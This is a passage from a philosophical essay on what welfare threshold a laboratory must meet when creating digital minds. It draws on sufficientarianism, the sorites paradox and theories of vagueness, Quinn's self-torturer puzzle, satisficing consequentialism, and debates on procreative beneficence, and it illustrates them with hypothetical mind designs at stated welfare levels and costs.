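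Davies objects that universal standards of this kind do not fit everyone. Some people with severe cognitive disabilities will never be able to form long-term plans, but they can have good lives because they are happy or have loving relationships. A highly dependent person might face no particular obstacles and still live badly for lack of support. Digital minds might differ from the typical human much more than any human does, so it is doubtful that human lives should set the standard for them.

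### Approval of having been created

Bostrom and Shulman propose a test that relies less on human standards. They note that what is good for an AI can be very different from what is good for a human. If an AI can evaluate its own creation, they think its makers should design and treat it so that it is likely to approve of having been created. Minds that cannot make that evaluation would need another test.

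Philosophers already disagree about how far to trust people's approval of their own lives. David Benatar, who argues that coming into existence is always a serious harm, thinks most people rate their lives too highly because they are biased towards optimism. Trisel replies that many of the studies behind this claim used Western college students, and that other studies found a pessimistic bias in many Japanese students. This weakens Benatar's claim about people in general. But nobody gave humans their biases on purpose, whereas a developer could deliberately make a mind glad to exist. The mind could then pass a test based on its own approval, but its gladness would be evidence of what the developer wanted, not of how well its life was going.

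Bostrom and Shulman anticipate this. To guard against what they call "engineered consent to misery", they treat a mind's probable misery as a reason not to create it, even if it would be glad to exist. They are also wary of relying on an AI's consent to work, because an unusually compliant AI that was in demand could copy itself until its copies formed an enormous exploited underclass, all of whom had consented. They still hold that designing an AI to have specific motivations is not generally wrong.

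The safeguard helps because it separates the mind's welfare from its opinion of its life. But it only rules out misery. A mind designed to be thrilled with a dull life at 1 would approve of its creation and would not be miserable. To exclude that mind, Bostrom and Shulman would have to appeal to their other proposal, that regulators should prevent the creation of minds without adequately good lives, and they don't say how good is adequate. Disapproval can mislead too, since a careless developer might create a mind with a life of 40 that can never be satisfied. So approval is better treated as evidence of how well a life is going than as the standard for it, and it is weaker evidence the more directly the designer shaped it.

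### Low lines and high lines

Zero is the most exact of these levels and also the lowest. Nielsen describes a dilemma for sufficientarians. If they set the line low, for example at basic needs, they have to treat the gap between the super-rich and people who barely get by as irrelevant to justice, which Casal and many others find incredible. If they set it high, for example at contentment, they count mild dissatisfaction as the same kind of deficiency as hunger, and so fail to recognise how urgent hunger is.

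A low line has the same problem when applied to created minds. If the line is at zero, a laboratory would be allowed to build a mind at welfare level 1 even when it could have built D for the same cost.

A high line has a different problem in that it forbids creating minds with very good lives. A laboratory with a line at 30 isn't neglecting anyone who is hungry, and it can still treat creating a mind at −5 as a far more serious wrong than creating one at 29. Steinbock raises a similar objection to high standards for parents. The higher the bar, she says, the less plausible it is that people must give up their dream of having a child because the child would have more than the usual problems.

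A company has no such dream to give up, so this argument applies to it less strongly than to parents. But someone who wants a high threshold still needs a positive reason for it, and Steinbock's reasons do not support a very high one. A mind that enjoys its life, learns and has friends already has the goods on her list, even if its life could be much better. She sets a somewhat higher threshold for a woman who could wait and have a different child to whom she would be a better mother, but that threshold depends on the available alternatives as well as on the life created.

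Nielsen credits Shields with making the dilemma less severe. If our reasons to benefit people weaken at the threshold without disappearing, we can set it fairly low without becoming indifferent to what happens above it. A laboratory could then have some reason to prefer D to B, even though it is permitted to build either.

These arguments favour a line somewhat above a life barely worth living and well below the best life anyone could have, which leaves a wide range of possible levels.

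### Lines that people choose

Timmer offers a way to choose a point within such a region. He distinguishes natural thresholds, which people find in the facts, from political thresholds, which depend on what people owe each other. The amount of money someone is content with is a natural threshold, and so is a calorie intake used to measure poverty. He thinks natural thresholds may not exist, and that any that do may be irrelevant to justice or differ between people.

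Once defenders of a political threshold have argued that justice needs some threshold, they can let a fair democratic procedure set the level instead of trying to discover it. If a critic asks why the line is at T and not T−1, defenders can answer that a fair procedure chose T. Timmer thinks this settles the matter provisionally, as long as people have ways to challenge the result.

A voting age can be defensible without being the only right one. Most countries let people vote at eighteen, and a few, such as Austria, at sixteen. Nobody's judgment suddenly improves on their eighteenth birthday, but a state that tested every citizen's maturity would invite abuse, so an age limit makes sense. A legislature can reasonably choose eighteen without being able to show that seventeen would be wrong. It could not reasonably choose five or fifty, because voters need some maturity and adults are entitled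 to a say.

The political defence therefore answers the objection that the exact figure is arbitrary, but it doesn't show that the figure falls in the right range. Legislators could follow a fair procedure and set the welfare threshold at 0 or 30, and we would still need reasons like those that rule out a voting age of five to tell whether they had made a mistake.

### Minds that cannot take part

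A fair procedure is also harder to design when the minds concerned do not exist yet. Sixteen-year-olds in most countries cannot vote on the voting age, but every legislator was once sixteen, and the sixteen-year-olds will soon be voters. Nobody who sets the first welfare threshold for digital minds will have been a digital mind. The participants are likely to include companies that would save money if the threshold were lower.

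The requirement that people be able to challenge the line helps a little. Once some created minds exist, they could object to the level on behalf of later ones, though too late to change the decision to create themselves. But minds designed to approve of their own creation are unlikely to object. Giving created minds the vote would add another problem. Bostrom and Shulman warn that once we can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, we must either modify the principle of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. Otherwise a company could create the voters who decide how good the lives of the minds it makes must be.

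Legislators could instead appoint trustees to speak for minds that do not exist yet, much as Feinberg's representative speaks for an infant. A trustee could say with some confidence that a life of unrelieved pain would be worse than none. Trustees could also make the choice of a threshold less biased, but they could not say whether 8 or 12 is enough without a view about what creators owe to the minds they make.

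One such reason favours setting the line too high over setting it too low. If the line is too low, some minds will have lives that are not good enough, whereas a line that is too high will prevent some minds from existing, and Steinbock holds that never existing is not bad for anyone. The loss would fall on people who would have benefited from those minds' work or company. Anyone who thinks an additional good life makes the world better will also count the missing lives as a loss, and will want a lower line.

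## If no exact point separates enough from not enough, is the threshold empty?

In ordinary use, "enough" has no exact boundary, though a legislature can vote to adopt a figure. Nobody can name the level of welfare at which a life stops being minimally decent, and a difference of 0.01 seems too small to matter anywhere on the scale. A critic can argue from this that the threshold rules nothing out.

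### From a heap of wheat to 4,001 designs

The argument is a version of the *sorites paradox*, named after *soros*, Greek for "heap", and usually credited by historians to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding one grain never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap. So two grains are not a heap, nor are three, and after 999,999 such steps we conclude that a million grains are not a heap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), the puzzle needs a series with a clear case at one end and a clear non-case at the other, in which neighbours differ so little that a word true of one seems bound to be true of the next.

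Designs for a created mind can form such a series. Suppose a laboratory has 4,001 of them. The first has a lifetime welfare of 40, like D, and each later design is 0.01 lower, down to 0. Suppose also that nobody has stipulated a line at 10, and the rule is only that a mind's life must be good enough. Three claims then look plausible:

- *Start.* The design at 40 is permissible.
- *Step.* If a design is permissible, so is the next one down, because a difference of 0.01 never turns a permissible design into an impermissible one.
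- *End.* The design at 0 is impermissible.

Start, Step and End cannot all be true, because Start and 4,000 applications of Step imply that the design at 0 is permissible. Someone who thinks a life only has to avoid being bad for its subject could give up End, since a life at 0 is not bad. But the laboratory could add another 4,000 designs, and the same reasoning would then permit a mind at −40, whose life is as bad as D's is good.

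The reasoning also runs upwards. Step rules out a change of verdict between neighbours in either direction, so an extra 0.01 never makes an impermissible design permissible. If the design at 0 is impermissible, then D is impermissible too. So if Step is true, either every design in the series is permissible or none is, which is a good reason to suspect Step.

Anyone with an exact standard can say where Step fails. If the line is at 10, it fails between the 3,001st design, at 10, and the next, at 9.99. Under the maximizing standard, it fails between the first design and the second, because only the first, at 40, is the best available. The paradox is therefore a problem for people who say "good enough" or "minimally decent" without giving a number, as most defenders of a threshold do.

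### Where the argument goes wrong

A word is *vague* if it has borderline cases, to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. Philosophers disagree about what makes a case borderline, and so about what is wrong with Step. To compare their answers, suppose every design at 12 or above is clearly good enough, every design at 8 or below clearly is not, and the 399 designs in between are borderline. Then A, B and C, at 9, 10 and 11, are borderline, and D is clearly good enough.

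| Response | Which claim it rejects | Result for the designs |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | Step, at one particular place | There is a sharp line between 8 and 12, but nobody can find it |
| Supervaluationism | Step, but at no particular place | Borderline designs have no determinate verdict |
| Degrees of truth | Step, which is very slightly less than true | "Good enough" becomes gradually less true from 12 down to 8 |
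| Nihilism | Start | No design is good enough |

Epistemicists, such as Timothy Williamson, hold that vagueness is a kind of ignorance. They think "heap" and "good enough" have sharp boundaries, which depend on how people use the words in ways too complicated for anyone to trace. Williamson adds that knowledge requires a margin for error, so someone who calls a design good enough when it is just above the hidden line is right by luck. A laboratory can therefore know that a design is good enough only if slightly worse designs would be good enough too.

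On this view, any of the 400 steps from 12 down to 8 might be the one that crosses the line. If all are equally likely, each has a 1 in 400 chance. People accept Step because they round that chance down to zero, and doing so 400 times leads to an absurd result.

Many philosophers find it very hard to believe that our imprecise use of words could set the threshold at 9.37 instead of 9.38. An epistemicist about morality might answer that facts about what creators owe determine the threshold, however people use the word "enough". But that is a claim about value, and it brings back the question of what a mind gains by reaching 9.37.

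Supervaluationists deny that there is a hidden fact about where the threshold lies. They hold that usage leaves several ways of making "good enough" precise, and that a statement is true only if it is true on all of them. Here the lowest permissible design could be anywhere from 8.01 to 12. D is permissible on every version, so it is true that the laboratory may build D. B is permissible on only some versions, so no further research on B would settle whether the laboratory may build it. Some claims about borderline designs are still true, such as that if A is good enough, so is C, because this holds wherever the line falls.

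Every version also has a last permissible design, so supervaluationists accept that some design is the last, but they reject any claim that a particular design is. Critics find this combination odd. Supervaluationists answer that only a claim about a particular design would commit them to a sharp boundary.

Other philosophers hold that truth comes in degrees, from 0 for wholly false to 1 for wholly true. Suppose "good enough" is true of a design with welfare *w* to degree (*w* − 8)/4 when *w* is between 8 and 12. Then "A is good enough" is true to degree 0.25, "B is good enough" to 0.5 and "C is good enough" to 0.75. Each step down lowers the degree by 0.0025. On a standard rule, when a conditional's second half is less true than its first, its degree of truth is 1 minus the difference, so each application of Step in this range is true to degree 0.9975. Each shortfall is small, but over the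 400 steps from 12 to 8 they add up to 1.

Critics ask why B should get 0.5 instead of 0.6. The formula also starts to fall at exactly 12, which looks like another sharp boundary. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, describes a smoother alternative that goes back to the mathematician Émile Borel. For "tall", Égré treats the threshold as a random quantity centred on 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm, so the probability that someone counts as tall rises with height along an S-shaped curve. With a threshold centred on 10 and a standard deviation of 1, the probability that a design is good enough would be about 16% for A, 50% for B and 84% for C.

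Égré also points out that words like "good" are vague about which features matter and how to weigh them. This surely applies to a good enough life, which might have a lot of pleasure but very little friendship. The designs use single scores, which obscure this second source of vagueness.

Peter Unger took the most radical view, arguing in 1979 that vague words apply to nothing, so there are no heaps. By the same reasoning, no life would be good enough, and nobody could permissibly create a mind or have a child. Few people would accept that conclusion to keep Step. On the other three views the threshold is not empty, because D passes and a design at 1 fails.

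### Day, dusk and night

Timmer reaches the same conclusion without choosing a theory of vagueness. He thinks critics who call every threshold arbitrary commit the *continuum fallacy* by inferring that there is no real distinction between two things because no particular point divides them. No exact moment separates day from night, but it would be absurd to conclude that day and night are the same.

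Decisions often don't require an exact threshold because the cases are clear. Some incomes plainly amount to deprivation wherever the poverty line falls. Timmer notes that after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, nobody needed an exact definition of basic needs to see that many survivors could not meet theirs. A regulator could forbid the creation of a mind that would spend its life in pain without knowing whether the welfare threshold is 9 or 11.

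Timmer's comparison with night shows that a blurred boundary can still be a boundary, but it gives maximizers no reason to accept a threshold. Everyone already agrees that night differs from day, whereas maximizers deny that reaching "enough" makes a creator's choice permissible.

A critic can also object that the borderline zone has no exact edges either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* observes that we are as uncertain about when twilight begins as about when day ends. Philosophers call this *higher-order vagueness*. The designs have this problem, since starting the zone at exactly 12 was pure stipulation. If "clearly permissible" replaces "permissible" in Start and Step, a new sorites runs down from 40. Adding a further zone between the clear cases and the borderline ones only moves the difficulty to the edges of that zone.

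Some philosophers deny that higher-order vagueness exists. Crispin Wright thinks there are no definite borderline cases, and Diana Raffman found that a minority of fluent speakers will draw a sharp line between yellow and orange. If higher-order vagueness is real, it is a problem for theories that divide statements neatly into true, false and indeterminate. It is much less of a problem for a threshold, because some cases are clear even when the edges are blurred. Noon is not twilight, and D is not a borderline design. Timmer allows that a critic can ask where a vague threshold's exact boundaries lie, and answers that public policy can tolerate limited arbitrariness.

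### A blurred line and a sudden break

The sorites paradox is about where the threshold lies, whereas Arneson and Casal's objection is about how much changes there. Someone can solve either problem without solving the other.

A bonus of 100 for reaching exactly 10 is precise, but it is the kind of break that Arneson finds implausible. Prioritarians don't have to recognise any break, but they can still call some lives "badly off", a phrase as vague as "heap".

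Epistemicism explains why Step is false but doesn't answer Arneson's complaint, since the verdict changes as abruptly at a hidden line as at a visible one. Supervaluationism doesn't answer it either, because every way of making "good enough" precise puts a change of verdict between two designs 0.01 apart. If building an inadequate mind is always a grave wrong, then a theory of degrees of truth makes it half true that building B is a grave wrong, so the accusation becomes true gradually while the wrong stays equally grave.

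Davies notes that an obstacle someone can barely manage may be almost the same size as one that is just too much for them, although the difference matters enormously to their life. This helps answer Arneson because it gives a reason for a large change in what we owe the person, but it does not show exactly when an obstacle becomes too much.

Letting the seriousness of a wrong grow with the shortfall answers the discontinuity objection and also makes vagueness less of a problem. If the line is somewhere from 8.01 to 12, building B at 10 involves a shortfall of between 0 and 2, so the laboratory may be acting wrongly, but not very wrongly. A mind at −5 would fall short by at least 13 wherever the line falls in that range. Uncertainty about the line is therefore large relative to the shortfall only when the shortfall is small.

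The blog post *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) raises a more basic doubt about aiming at "enough". It holds that a vague level of sufficiency is a strange goal, and that our interest in avoiding pain is "not vague but merely graded", since less pain is always better. People who care about created minds in this way want those minds' lives to go better, and don't need the word "enough". A defender of the threshold can share this concern and still think that creators have a limited duty. Even someone with purely graded concerns will have to say when a creator has done what duty requires.

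### Thousands of harmless savings

People discussing whether a pile of wheat is a heap can decline to answer, but a laboratory about to start a program must either build the design or not. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, calls this kind of case a *practical sorites*.

Elson takes an example from Richard Tuck. A shepherd wants to build a cairn, a pile of stones to guide him in the hills, by nightfall. One stone never turns a mere collection into a cairn, so he always has a reason to rest a little longer before he starts, and by evening he has no cairn. If a cairn were exactly 15 stones, and each took half an hour to move, a shepherd with ten hours of daylight could rest for two and a half hours and then begin. The shepherd with no exact number goes wrong by treating every delay as harmless, when some delay must leave him too little time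 to build the cairn.

Now suppose the laboratory starts with D and looks for savings. One engineer reduces the memory available for the mind's hobbies, and another shortens its conversations. Each cut saves $10,000 and lowers the mind's lifetime welfare by 0.01, a loss that every engineer regards as negligible. After 3,000 cuts the laboratory has saved $30 million and the design is at 10, level with B. After 4,000 it has saved $40 million and has a design that no one ever proposed, for a mind whose life would be worth nothing to that mind.

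Warren Quinn devised a similar case about a single person in *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990). *The Problem of Self-Torture* (White, 2015) quotes his description of a medical device, with settings from 0 to 1,000, that passes an electric current through the wearer's body. Each week the wearer may turn it up by one setting and receive $10,000, but may never turn it down. Neighbouring settings feel the same, so it always seems sensible to take the money. At the top setting the wearer has $10 million and is in so much pain that he would give back all the money to switch the device off.

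One response is that the steps are not harmless. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy imagine the wearer trying each setting many times and describing how it feels. Since the lowest and highest settings feel very different, the descriptions must change between some neighbouring settings. The wearer might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next 4% of the time, which is evidence that the second hurts more. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, reply that the wearer may care only about how the current feels now, and that a different description on another occasion does not prove a difference in present feeling.

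Their reply does not help the engineers. By stipulation, each cut lowers the mind's welfare by 0.01, whether or not anyone can detect it. Tests may not distinguish two neighbouring designs, but designs 500 cuts apart differ by 5 points. If a loss of 40 points is not worth $40 million, then the average cut is not worth $10,000. Some cuts might be worthwhile, but the laboratory cannot defend all of them by treating 0.01 as zero.

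The laboratory's case is also worse than Quinn's in two ways. Quinn's subject both receives the money and suffers the pain, whereas here the company saves the money and the mind has the poorer life. And if the engineers make the cuts before any mind exists, nobody loses by them, because a mind built after 4,000 cuts may never have been able to have D's life. The engineers can then say that each loss is tiny and that it is nobody's loss. A threshold deals with both excuses, because it applies to the life that results, however small the last cut was.

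Responsibility can be spread among thousands of people. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each increase the current in every victim's body by an amount too small to notice, but who together cause agony. He argued that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. Applying his idea to 4,000 engineers who each make one cut would mean assessing all the cuts together. The idea would need some adjustment for minds that do not exist yet, since the cuts may result in a worse life without making anyone worse off.

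### How to stop in time

Most philosophers who write about Quinn's puzzle advise the wearer to choose a stopping point in advance and keep to it. White agrees that this is useful advice but denies that it explains the mistake, because someone who ended up in agony without ever making a plan would also have acted irrationally. Tenenbaum and Raffman think a whole pattern of choices can be irrational even if no single choice in it is. White objects that this doesn't help the wearer decide what to do this week.

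White's own answer is to compare each new setting with all the earlier ones, not only the last. The wearer should go on only if doing so could have been part of a plan that was reasonable to adopt at the start. If small differences are too hard to judge, he can use a coarser series, such as 0, 50, 100, with gaps large enough for him to tell when the pain is clearly no longer worth the money. The laboratory could similarly compare every proposal with D. At 1,000 cuts, its engineers would ask whether $10 million justifies a loss of 10 points, instead of asking at each cut whether $10,000 justifies a loss of 0.01.

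That procedure assumes a view about how much welfare a company may trade for money, and a threshold is one way of limiting the trade. A threshold works badly if all that matters is whether the design passes. Elson distinguishes wanting something to reach a standard, like the shepherd who wants a cairn, from wanting more or less of something, like the wearer who wants less pain. Once it is too late to build a cairn, the shepherd has no reason to move any stones. Likewise, a company that cared only about reaching "good enough", and had decided to build a substandard mind anyway, would see no reason to stop cutting at 7. If the wrong grows with the shortfall, the company has a reason to stop at every point below the threshold.

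A sharp line drawn by convention would end the run of cuts in a definite place. With the line at 10, the cut that takes a design to 9.99 breaks the rule, however little it matters in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on vagueness suggests judging such stipulations by their simplicity, their usefulness and how well they preserve ordinary judgments. A line among the borderline cases, between 8 and 12 here, overturns no clear verdict. On Raffman's theory of vagueness, competent speakers moving along a series may stop using a word at any of several places, each arbitrary but none a mistake. The engineers could therefore always stop one design later without misusing "good enough", unless a public rule fixed where they had to stop.

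But the rule also permits companies to lower welfare to exactly 10, and those that want to save money would do so. Nobody can measure welfare to the nearest hundredth, so if errors in both directions are equally likely, about half the minds that measure 10 will really be below it. A safety margin reduces this risk. If measurement errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a design that measures 12 has only about a 2% chance of being below 10.

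Better instruments would justify a smaller margin against error, but they would not show whether a life at 10 is good enough. The margin between 10 and 12 can also disappear gradually unless 12 is as firm a limit as 10 was. An engineer could say that a design at 11.99 is practically as safe as one at 12, then make the same claim about 11.98, and so on down to 10.

Timmer lists three ways to treat people when it is unclear whether they have enough. Decision-makers can treat them as if they were below the threshold, put the burden of proof on anyone who says they are above it, or use their own discretion. For existing people, the first option is generous, because the worst result is usually that someone gets help they did not need. For created minds, the same option means that the laboratory does not build the design, so nobody is helped. The reason for caution is then that creating an inadequate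 life is worse than creating none, which is also the reason for setting a line too high rather than too low.

The burden of proof has a separate justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that if you admit a ferry is a borderline case of "seaworthy", you admit that you do not know it is seaworthy. Passengers can reasonably expect more than that from the owner. Likewise, a laboratory that calls its design borderline admits that it does not know the mind's life will be good enough, and unlike a passenger, the mind cannot refuse the risk.

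If all borderline designs count as below the line, the laboratory may not build A, B or C, but it may build anything clearly good enough. Since no exact point marks where the clear cases begin, a regulator who wants a firm rule must also choose a number here, perhaps 12, which makes the default a conventional line at the top of the borderline zone. Putting the burden of proof on the developer avoids a fixed number, but it lets a company argue that its new design is practically identical to the last one approved. The regulator can block that argument by comparing every application with the same reference design. Discretion is the weakest of the three options if the company holds it, because the company would save the $10,000 by deciding that 9.99 is close enough.

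## Is it acceptable to ignore gains above the line?

In her 2007 critique of sufficientarianism, Casal imagined hospitals that already give every patient enough care and then receive a donation that includes spare rooms for visitors, delicious meals and the best of world cinema. The administrators could share these luxuries among all the patients or reserve them for a few. Casal thinks reserving them would be unfair, but someone who accepts the negative thesis has no grounds to object, because everybody already has enough.

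This is the indifference objection, and it becomes starker when applied to created minds. Suppose designs C and D, with welfare levels of 11 and 40, cost the same. Both are above the line at 10, so the threshold standard permits the laboratory to build either. In Casal's hospital, somebody enjoys the luxuries whatever the administrators decide, and the complaint is about who gets them, whereas if the laboratory builds C, nobody gets the other 29 points.

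Not every sufficientarian would be indifferent here. Benbaji's *Sufficiency or Priority?* describes the philosopher Roger Crisp's view, which gives absolute priority to people below the threshold. Above it, nobody has priority, but benefits still count, and they matter more the larger they are and the more people receive them. Someone who applied Crisp's view to creation would presumably say that D is the better choice, and would need a further argument to show that the laboratory may choose the worse option.

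Shields rejects the negative thesis too. According to Vandamme's *Why not More Equality?*, one of Shields's reasons is that the thesis cannot condemn policies that take more from people who have just enough than from people who have far more than enough. Vandamme distinguishes indifference to inequalities above the line, the view that they are not unjust, from agnosticism, which withholds judgment about them. There are practical reasons for agnosticism, such as the urgency of deprivation. A regulator might likewise set a floor first and postpone the question of C and D. But a laboratory choosing between the two designs cannot postpone it, and anyone who tells the laboratory that C is permissible is no longer agnostic. Vandamme also warns that people who benefit from an inequality may be biased towards indifference. A company that could save money by building C has the same reason to distrust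 its own judgment.

### Three prices for the better design

The saving might be a legitimate reason to build C, so it matters how much more D costs. Suppose C costs $10 million.

| Price of D | Extra cost over C | Extra cost per point of welfare |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million (the same) | none | none |
| $10.5 million (5% more) | $0.5 million | about $17,000 |
| $100 million (ten times more) | $90 million | about $3.1 million |

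For comparison, the engineers who reduced D in steps of 0.01 saved $1 million for each point they removed. If the justification for building C is cost, it should be strong at the highest price and disappear when the prices are equal, so anyone who defends C at equal prices needs another reason.

### Choosing what is good enough

In a 1984 symposium, Michael Slote defended the idea that an act can be right because its results are good enough, even if better results were available. One of his examples is a hotel manager who offers a free cabin to a poor family stranded outside with a broken-down car. The manager looks through the list of empty cabins only until he finds one that is in good repair and large enough. Few people would say that he acted wrongly by not searching for the best one.

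Philip Pettit, who replied to Slote in the same symposium, accepted that settling for good enough can be a sensible strategy, since searching takes time and effort. But he found no reason to take the worse of two options when both are already in view and the better one costs no more. The manager's conduct seems fine because looking further would be a nuisance. If he already had the keys to two cabins in his hand and gave the family the shabbier one for no reason, he would seem odd or even unkind. The laboratory choosing between C and D at the same price is like the manager with both keys.

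A laboratory might have no best design to choose, because its engineers could always improve a design a little further at no cost. They would then have to stop somewhere, which is a good reason to allow them to stop at a very high level. But this reason does not justify building C when the only alternative is D.

Bradley (2006), in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, raises a worse problem. He argues that several versions of the view all permit people to bring about a worse outcome in order to prevent a better one. Suppose an automated production line is about to build D, and a technician switches it to C. The result is still above 10, so an absolute threshold permits the switch. *Satisficing and substantive values* describes a comparative version, which requires the result to be reasonably close to the best. This limits how much worse the technician may make the outcome, but still permits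 making it worse. If "close" means within a tenth of the best, the technician may not switch from D to C but may switch from D to a design at 37.

Bradley also rejects versions that take account of personal sacrifice. A careless version might let people settle for a good enough result whenever the best result would require a sacrifice. Suppose the technician could build a design at 45 by giving up her weekend. Under this rule she does not have to build it, so she may switch the line from D to C, even though leaving it alone would require no sacrifice.

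Chappell's *Willpower Satisficing* avoids this by changing the rule so that an act is permissible only if it does at least as much good as every alternative that is either acceptably burdensome or no more burdensome than the act itself. The technician may skip the weekend's work if it is too burdensome, but must leave the line alone, because that does more good than interfering and is no more burdensome.

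### How much effort morality can demand

Chappell measures burdens by willpower. Someone who has never thought of giving away a large part of their savings would find it very hard to do so. Suppose instead that they arranged the transfer while sleepwalking, and a dream got them used to the idea. They would lose the same amount of money, but letting the transfer go through would take much less effort, and Chappell thinks morality would be asking less of them. On this view, morality can demand only as much effort as the person needs to show adequate concern for others. Selfish people start further from adequate concern, so they may have to make more effort.

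If C and D cost the same and are equally easy to choose, the laboratory must build D. It must probably also build D at 5% more, since approving an extra $500,000 takes little willpower for an executive with a budget of millions, and an executive who struggles because she cares nothing about the mind's welfare is not excused. The willpower view is less convincing if D costs ten times as much. If other uses of the extra $90 million would do more good than the improvement from C to D, the laboratory need not build D. But if D is still the better outcome, then on this view a rich laboratory whose managers find it easy to spend money must build it. How hard the managers find it to approve the spending has little to do with what the company loses by it. Chappell mentions, but does not favour, a hybrid view that would also count losses of welfare, which seems to fit companies better.

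Weber (2025), in *When Enough Is Not Enough*, reports Joe Slater's objection to any fixed limit on the burdens morality can impose. You are caught in a bear trap while a runaway trolley heads for a group of people, and you can free yourself only by losing a leg. You could then stop the trolley by pushing a heavy man off a nearby bridge, or hobble a little further and push a sandbag off another. Losing a leg is already more than morality can demand, and reaching the sandbag is slightly harder than reaching the man, so a rule with a fixed limit permits you to kill him. A small charity might be in a similar position if even C's $10 million were more than morality could require it to sacrifice. The rule would then let it build C, even though D would provide 29 more points for 5% more money. Chappell says the limit should vary so that nobody may skip an enormous gain to avoid a little extra effort,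 but Weber finds no account of how it would vary.

Weber drops the fixed limit and compares gains with burdens directly. One act may not be chosen over a better alternative if the alternative is no more burdensome, or if the ratio

(extra good achieved) ÷ (extra burden imposed)

is high enough. Using money as a rough stand-in for burden, D offers 58 points per extra $1 million at the 5% price and about 0.32 at the tenfold price. Any required ratio between those figures gives the same verdicts, namely that the laboratory must build D at the lower price and may build C at the higher one. The range is wide enough that nobody needs an exact figure to settle either case.

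The ratio also explains why small gains can be optional even when they take little effort or money. Weber imagines having a spare bouquet that would slightly please an elderly neighbour, but the weather is bad and the chair is comfortable. Staying home does not seem blameworthy. Similarly, a laboratory need not spend an extra $500,000 to replace C with a design at 11.01, which would yield only 0.02 points per $1 million. But a high price is no excuse if the gain is large enough. If D's welfare were 4,000, it would offer about 44 points per $1 million even at ten times the price of C.

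These repairs save the idea of doing less than the best, but not the line at 10, which plays no part in any of the calculations. Chappell states that no set level of utility makes an outcome good enough. A defender of the threshold could combine the two ideas, so that the laboratory may never build a mind below 10, and above 10 it must accept any improvement that requires little sacrifice for its size. That standard is plausible, but adopting it means giving up the claim that gains above the line do not matter.

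### A reason that is not an obligation

Some critics of procreative beneficence, Savulescu and Kahane's principle that parents should select the child with the best expected life, would resist even a requirement to make improvements that involve no sacrifice. Saunders (2014), in *Is procreative beneficence obligatory?*, accuses Savulescu of sliding from the claim that parents have a moral reason to choose the best-off child to the claim that they are obligated to. Many philosophers think we have moral reasons to perform heroic or very generous acts, called *supererogatory* acts, that we have no obligation to perform.

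Sparrow (2007), in *Procreative Beneficence, Obligation, and Eugenics*, finds the same slide in one of Savulescu's comparisons. Savulescu says that parents "should" choose the best child in the sense in which smokers should stop smoking. But telling a smoker to stop can be advice, which no longer applies if he values nicotine more than a long life, or a moral demand, which applies whatever he values. An obligation has to be a moral demand. Savulescu seems to base the parents' obligation on their own desires, which gives them a reason to choose the best child but leaves them free to have other reasons.

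This gives the threshold standard a better answer to Casal in the laboratory case. The standard concerns what is permissible, so its defender can agree that D is better than C, praise a laboratory that builds D, and deny only that the laboratory must build it. This answers the charge that the defender sees no value in the 29 points, but it does not show that the laboratory has no obligation to secure them.

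The answer is most persuasive when the better option is ten times the price, since supererogatory acts typically involve a sacrifice. Someone who runs into a burning building to save a stranger risks their life, and we hesitate to demand that. If the better option is only 5% more expensive, the sacrifice is small compared with the gain. If the price is the same, the laboratory would be earning praise for something that cost it nothing. Chappell makes a similar point about simple thresholds, which imply that someone who lazes in a chair has gone beyond the call of duty if doing nothing happens to produce a great deal of good. Saunders's distinction allows a free improvement to be optional, but the defender still has to explain why this one is.

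### Nobody has a complaint

One explanation is that obligations arise from the claims of others, and nobody has a claim to D's welfare. Boonin would therefore say that a laboratory wrongs no one by building C, and would compare the laboratory to a person who declines to give a small sum to save a distant child.

The comparison with charity works best when D costs 5% more than C, because the laboratory also keeps a modest sum that it could have spent on a much better result. It doesn't work at equal prices. Suppose there are two buttons, both free and equally easy to reach, and one of them saves the distant child. Most people would think you had to press that one. Boonin could reply that the child who dies has a complaint, whereas no mind has a complaint about C. But then the comparison no longer helps, and the argument depends entirely on the claim that building C wrongs no one. The cost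 of D becomes irrelevant too, since that would be true at all three prices.

That position is consistent, but it does little to help someone defending a line at 10. A laboratory that builds A could use the same excuse, that there is no victim. And the excuse fails altogether if C and D are two settings of the same mind.

Sparrow is sympathetic to parents and admits that it is hard to say what is wrong with a choice that harms no identifiable child, but he does not accept that the lack of an identifiable victim settles the matter. He thinks any obligations here must come from concern for the interests of the child, whichever child that turns out to be, because a sentient being will have to live with the decision.

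### Reasons that depend on creating someone

Frick agrees that we have no reason to create people just because they would be happy, but thinks that a creator who does go ahead has reason to prefer D. He compares creating someone with making a promise. I have no reason to promise to walk your dog tomorrow just because I could keep the promise, but if I know that I would break it, I have a reason not to make it. In another of his examples, having a working oxygen mask is no reason to climb Everest, but lacking one is a reason not to climb it. On his view, a person's welfare matters only if the person exists, just as the need for oxygen matters only if I climb.

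Frick's basic requirement gives me a moral reason to make a conditional true: if I bring someone into existence, I see to it that their life is at least worth living. I can comply by giving the person a life worth living or by creating nobody. If a disease guarantees that any child I have will be miserable, I can comply only by not having a child, so I have a reason not to have one. If the child would be happy, I can comply either way, so I have no reason to choose one over the other.

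So far this requires only enough, with the line at zero. But needs can be met more or less fully. A climber choosing between a mask like Edmund Hillary's in 1953 and a modern one has a reason to take the modern one, even if the old one would do. Frick therefore adds two requirements. If I could create the same person with a better or a worse life, I have a reason to choose the better life. If I could create one of two different people, I have a reason to create the one who would be better off. Both reasons are *contrastive*, which means that they favour one option over another, but not over every alternative. They give the laboratory a reason to build D instead of C, but not to build D instead of nothing. Because the requirements cover both cases, the laboratory does not need to know whether C and D would be the same individual.

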